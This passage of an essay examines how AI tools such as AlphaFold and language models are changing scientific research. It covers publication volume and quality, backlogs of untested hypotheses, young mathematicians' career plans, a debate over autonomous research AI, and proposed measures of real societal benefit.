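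Early drug development hasn't shifted in the same way. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether potential drugs act on a protein, and found no clear move towards the newly predicted proteins within three years. The estimate is imprecise, and companies don't publish many of their tests. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists must first learn what the proteins do and whether they matter in disease. That basic research is now growing, so drug development may follow. A lack of promising targets doesn't seem to be holding it back, since an American research programme estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these.

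Biologists still determine about as many protein structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold, often using one of its predictions as a starting point. These experiments give them a chance to find AlphaFold's mistakes, although an experiment that starts from a prediction is a less independent test of it.

The people who released the predictions also left out viral proteins for safety reasons, so even a tool that broadened research did so within limits people had chosen. They could exclude these proteins because the predictions came from one source and viral proteins are an easy category to define.

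### More papers and weaker signs of quality

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in Science in December 2025, looked for signs of AI-generated text in about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After scientists began using language models, their output rose by about a third in the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half in repositories for biology and the social sciences. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had some of the largest gains, probably because they benefited most from help with English.

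The quality of this additional work is less clear. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published in a journal later if their language was more complex, but this relationship was reversed for AI-assisted papers. Busy reviewers could once use polished writing as a rough sign of care, though it was never a good test of whether a result is true, and that sign is becoming unreliable.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that language model users cited a wider range of work, including more books and newer, less-cited papers. This is another reason not to assume that every kind of AI narrows research. But the method for detecting AI text is imperfect, and the data end in mid-2024, when scientists used language models mainly for writing and coding.

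Many scientists use AI without expecting it to improve their work. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. One explanation is that universities and funders reward speed and volume. A scientist who ignores a tool that triples colleagues' output may lose a job to one of them, even if both would prefer to write fewer and better papers.

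### Ideas are piling up faster than tests

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists described a shift towards questions that were more likely to produce results.

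Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall writes that AI helps less with physical experiments. Codreanu says in an interview with Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

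A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while scientists test more of them, so a growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean that science is getting worse. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test 15 of them, and AI raises these numbers to 40 and 24. The laboratory now tests 60% more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by 16 a year instead of 5. This backlog is also less dangerous than the backlog of unassessed innovations in the earlier calculation, because an untested hypothesis harms nobody until someone acts on it.

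But the laboratory now tests only 60% of its ideas, down from 75%, so how it chooses them matters more. If scientists choose safe questions, or let an AI judge choose for them, some of the most valuable ideas may wait indefinitely, as may tests that could show a popular treatment to be useless.

The seven-hour figure may be inaccurate because people are not very good at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at estimating the time they save.

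Records of what scientists ask AI avoid this problem. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked AI to suggest what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

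This is some of the most direct evidence that AI already influences the direction of research, even though scientists still decide which suggestions to pursue. If thousands of scientists ask the same few models, they may receive similar suggestions, which could lead to the loss of variety that some simulations predict. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. They didn't necessarily accept the other answers uncritically, since they may have checked them without saying so in the chat.

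Liao and colleagues also report that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The people in this study had joined a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. The companies that make the models have the best data. Google employees led the study by Codreanu and colleagues. Two of the ChatGPT study's three authors work at OpenAI, and the third is a paid contractor there. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. Outside researchers mostly have to wait for publications, which appear much later.

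### Who will check results in future

Testing also requires people who understand the work, and some of those training to do it are thinking of leaving. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

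Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone responded before OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on October 6, a release that may have changed many opinions.

The survey also didn't measure how much the chance had fallen, so its results are consistent with either a small or a large drop in the number who stay. Suppose 100 young mathematicians each had a 50% chance of staying, and the chance falls for 70 of them. If it falls by five percentage points, about 46 or 47 of the 100 will stay instead of 50. If it falls by 30 points, about 29 will.

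People still need to interpret a proof after Lean has verified it. Brandenberger and colleagues use "proof digestion" to mean the work that takes mathematicians from a formally validated proof to a deep understanding of it. The people who might do this work in 2040 are students now. One respondent suggested giving students small projects that AI could easily do, because students learn by doing them. Another feared that universities would rather pay 2,000 for a professor's use of AI than 40,000 a year for a young researcher.

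Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, are more optimistic, arguing that mathematicians will still have plenty to do, such as interpreting AI-generated results, correcting errors in older papers and explaining mathematics to others. They want departments to judge candidates more by talks, discussions and oral examinations, and less by publication lists. Departments would then train and hire people who can check AI's work. But most departments have yet to change how they hire, and young mathematicians are making career decisions now.

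Other sciences may have a similar problem. Hao and colleagues found that teams publishing AI-assisted papers had an average of 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer scientists overall, since there may be more teams. But each project trains fewer people and has fewer people who could notice a problem and object.

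### Does science need autonomous AI?

Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, argues that it does not. The tools in question plan their own work and carry it out without constant human supervision. Hosseini answers three arguments for using them:

- **Health:** faster discovery improves health only if it serves human values. People disagree about those values, and nobody can easily translate them into rules that a machine will follow.
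- **Cost:** estimates of savings often leave out the costs of developing and maintaining the tools, their environmental damage, human supervision and the work of correcting errors.
- **Climate change:** people already know enough to act, and mainly need better policies. AI also uses a lot of energy and produces many results of low quality that people then have to sort through.

Hosseini also worries that scientists who don't know how a system reached its result will tell the public about the result but not its uncertainties. Hosseini thinks safeguards are not enough because people can often get around them, and wants AI to check and strengthen what people produce instead of having people check what AI produces.

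The strongest reply is that people would benefit from faster progress. If autonomous research delivered a treatment three years early, and the treatment saved 20,000 lives a year, refusing to use such research would lead to 60,000 deaths, though nobody could identify which people would have been saved. The economic gains could also be very large. Codreanu and colleagues note that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and that ageing and government debt now threaten this growth. If AI raised growth to 2.5%, people would be about 16% richer after 30 years than at 2%.

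In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) says that AI can solve "root node" problems, which hold back work on many others. Predicting protein structures is the main example. If Kohli is right, one discovery can have benefits well beyond its own field.

A weakness of this reply is that Hosseini objects only to autonomous tools. AlphaFold is an instrument, so its benefits don't count in favour of autonomy. The relevant question is how much faster progress would be with autonomous research than with scientists who use AI at every step, and nobody has measured this for medicine. Hill and Stein warn that even vast improvements in research don't guarantee large gains in health in the short to medium term, because clinical trials remain slow.

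A full calculation must also include the risks. If the research that saves 60,000 lives also carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills ten million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. Experiments on dangerous pathogens might carry a risk that large, but a search among medicines that doctors already prescribe is very unlikely to.

Hosseini's conclusion therefore seems too broad. Hosseini wants tools for "impactful work that we cannot do alone", and the AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP seems to meet that standard with little risk. Autonomous laboratories might also help with physical experiments, where scientists say AI currently helps least.

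The proposal to use AI for checking is stronger, and even people who care only about speed have a reason to support it. If ideas are already accumulating faster than scientists can test them, a system that finds errors or identifies the most informative test will add more than another system that generates ideas.

### Outcomes that would measure benefit

None of these studies measures benefit to society. A paper can receive thousands of citations without helping anyone, and a scientist can use seven spare hours to develop a harmful product. Even research on neglected proteins benefits the public only if it eventually leads to something useful.

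For medicine, better measures would include years of healthy life, deaths from the diseases that researchers targeted, and serious side effects that doctors discover after approval. Researchers could extend Hill and Stein's method to some of these by comparing diseases whose main proteins gained a structure in 2021 with diseases whose proteins already had one. They could then see whether new treatments and death rates changed differently between the two groups. A new drug often takes more than ten years to develop, so this comparison is unlikely to give a clear answer before the 2030s.

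Measuring a discovery's effect on farming would require data on soil quality and downstream pollution as well as harvests. Household incomes would be a more informative measure of its effect on the economy than the profits of companies that adopt it, because profits leave out everyone else's losses.

Researchers could also test the built-in check directly by measuring how long people take to notice harm after they start using an innovation, and how often they then abandon it. They would need these figures for both human and AI-generated discoveries. Governments already collect much of the data on health, pollution and income, but their records don't show which innovations came from AI.
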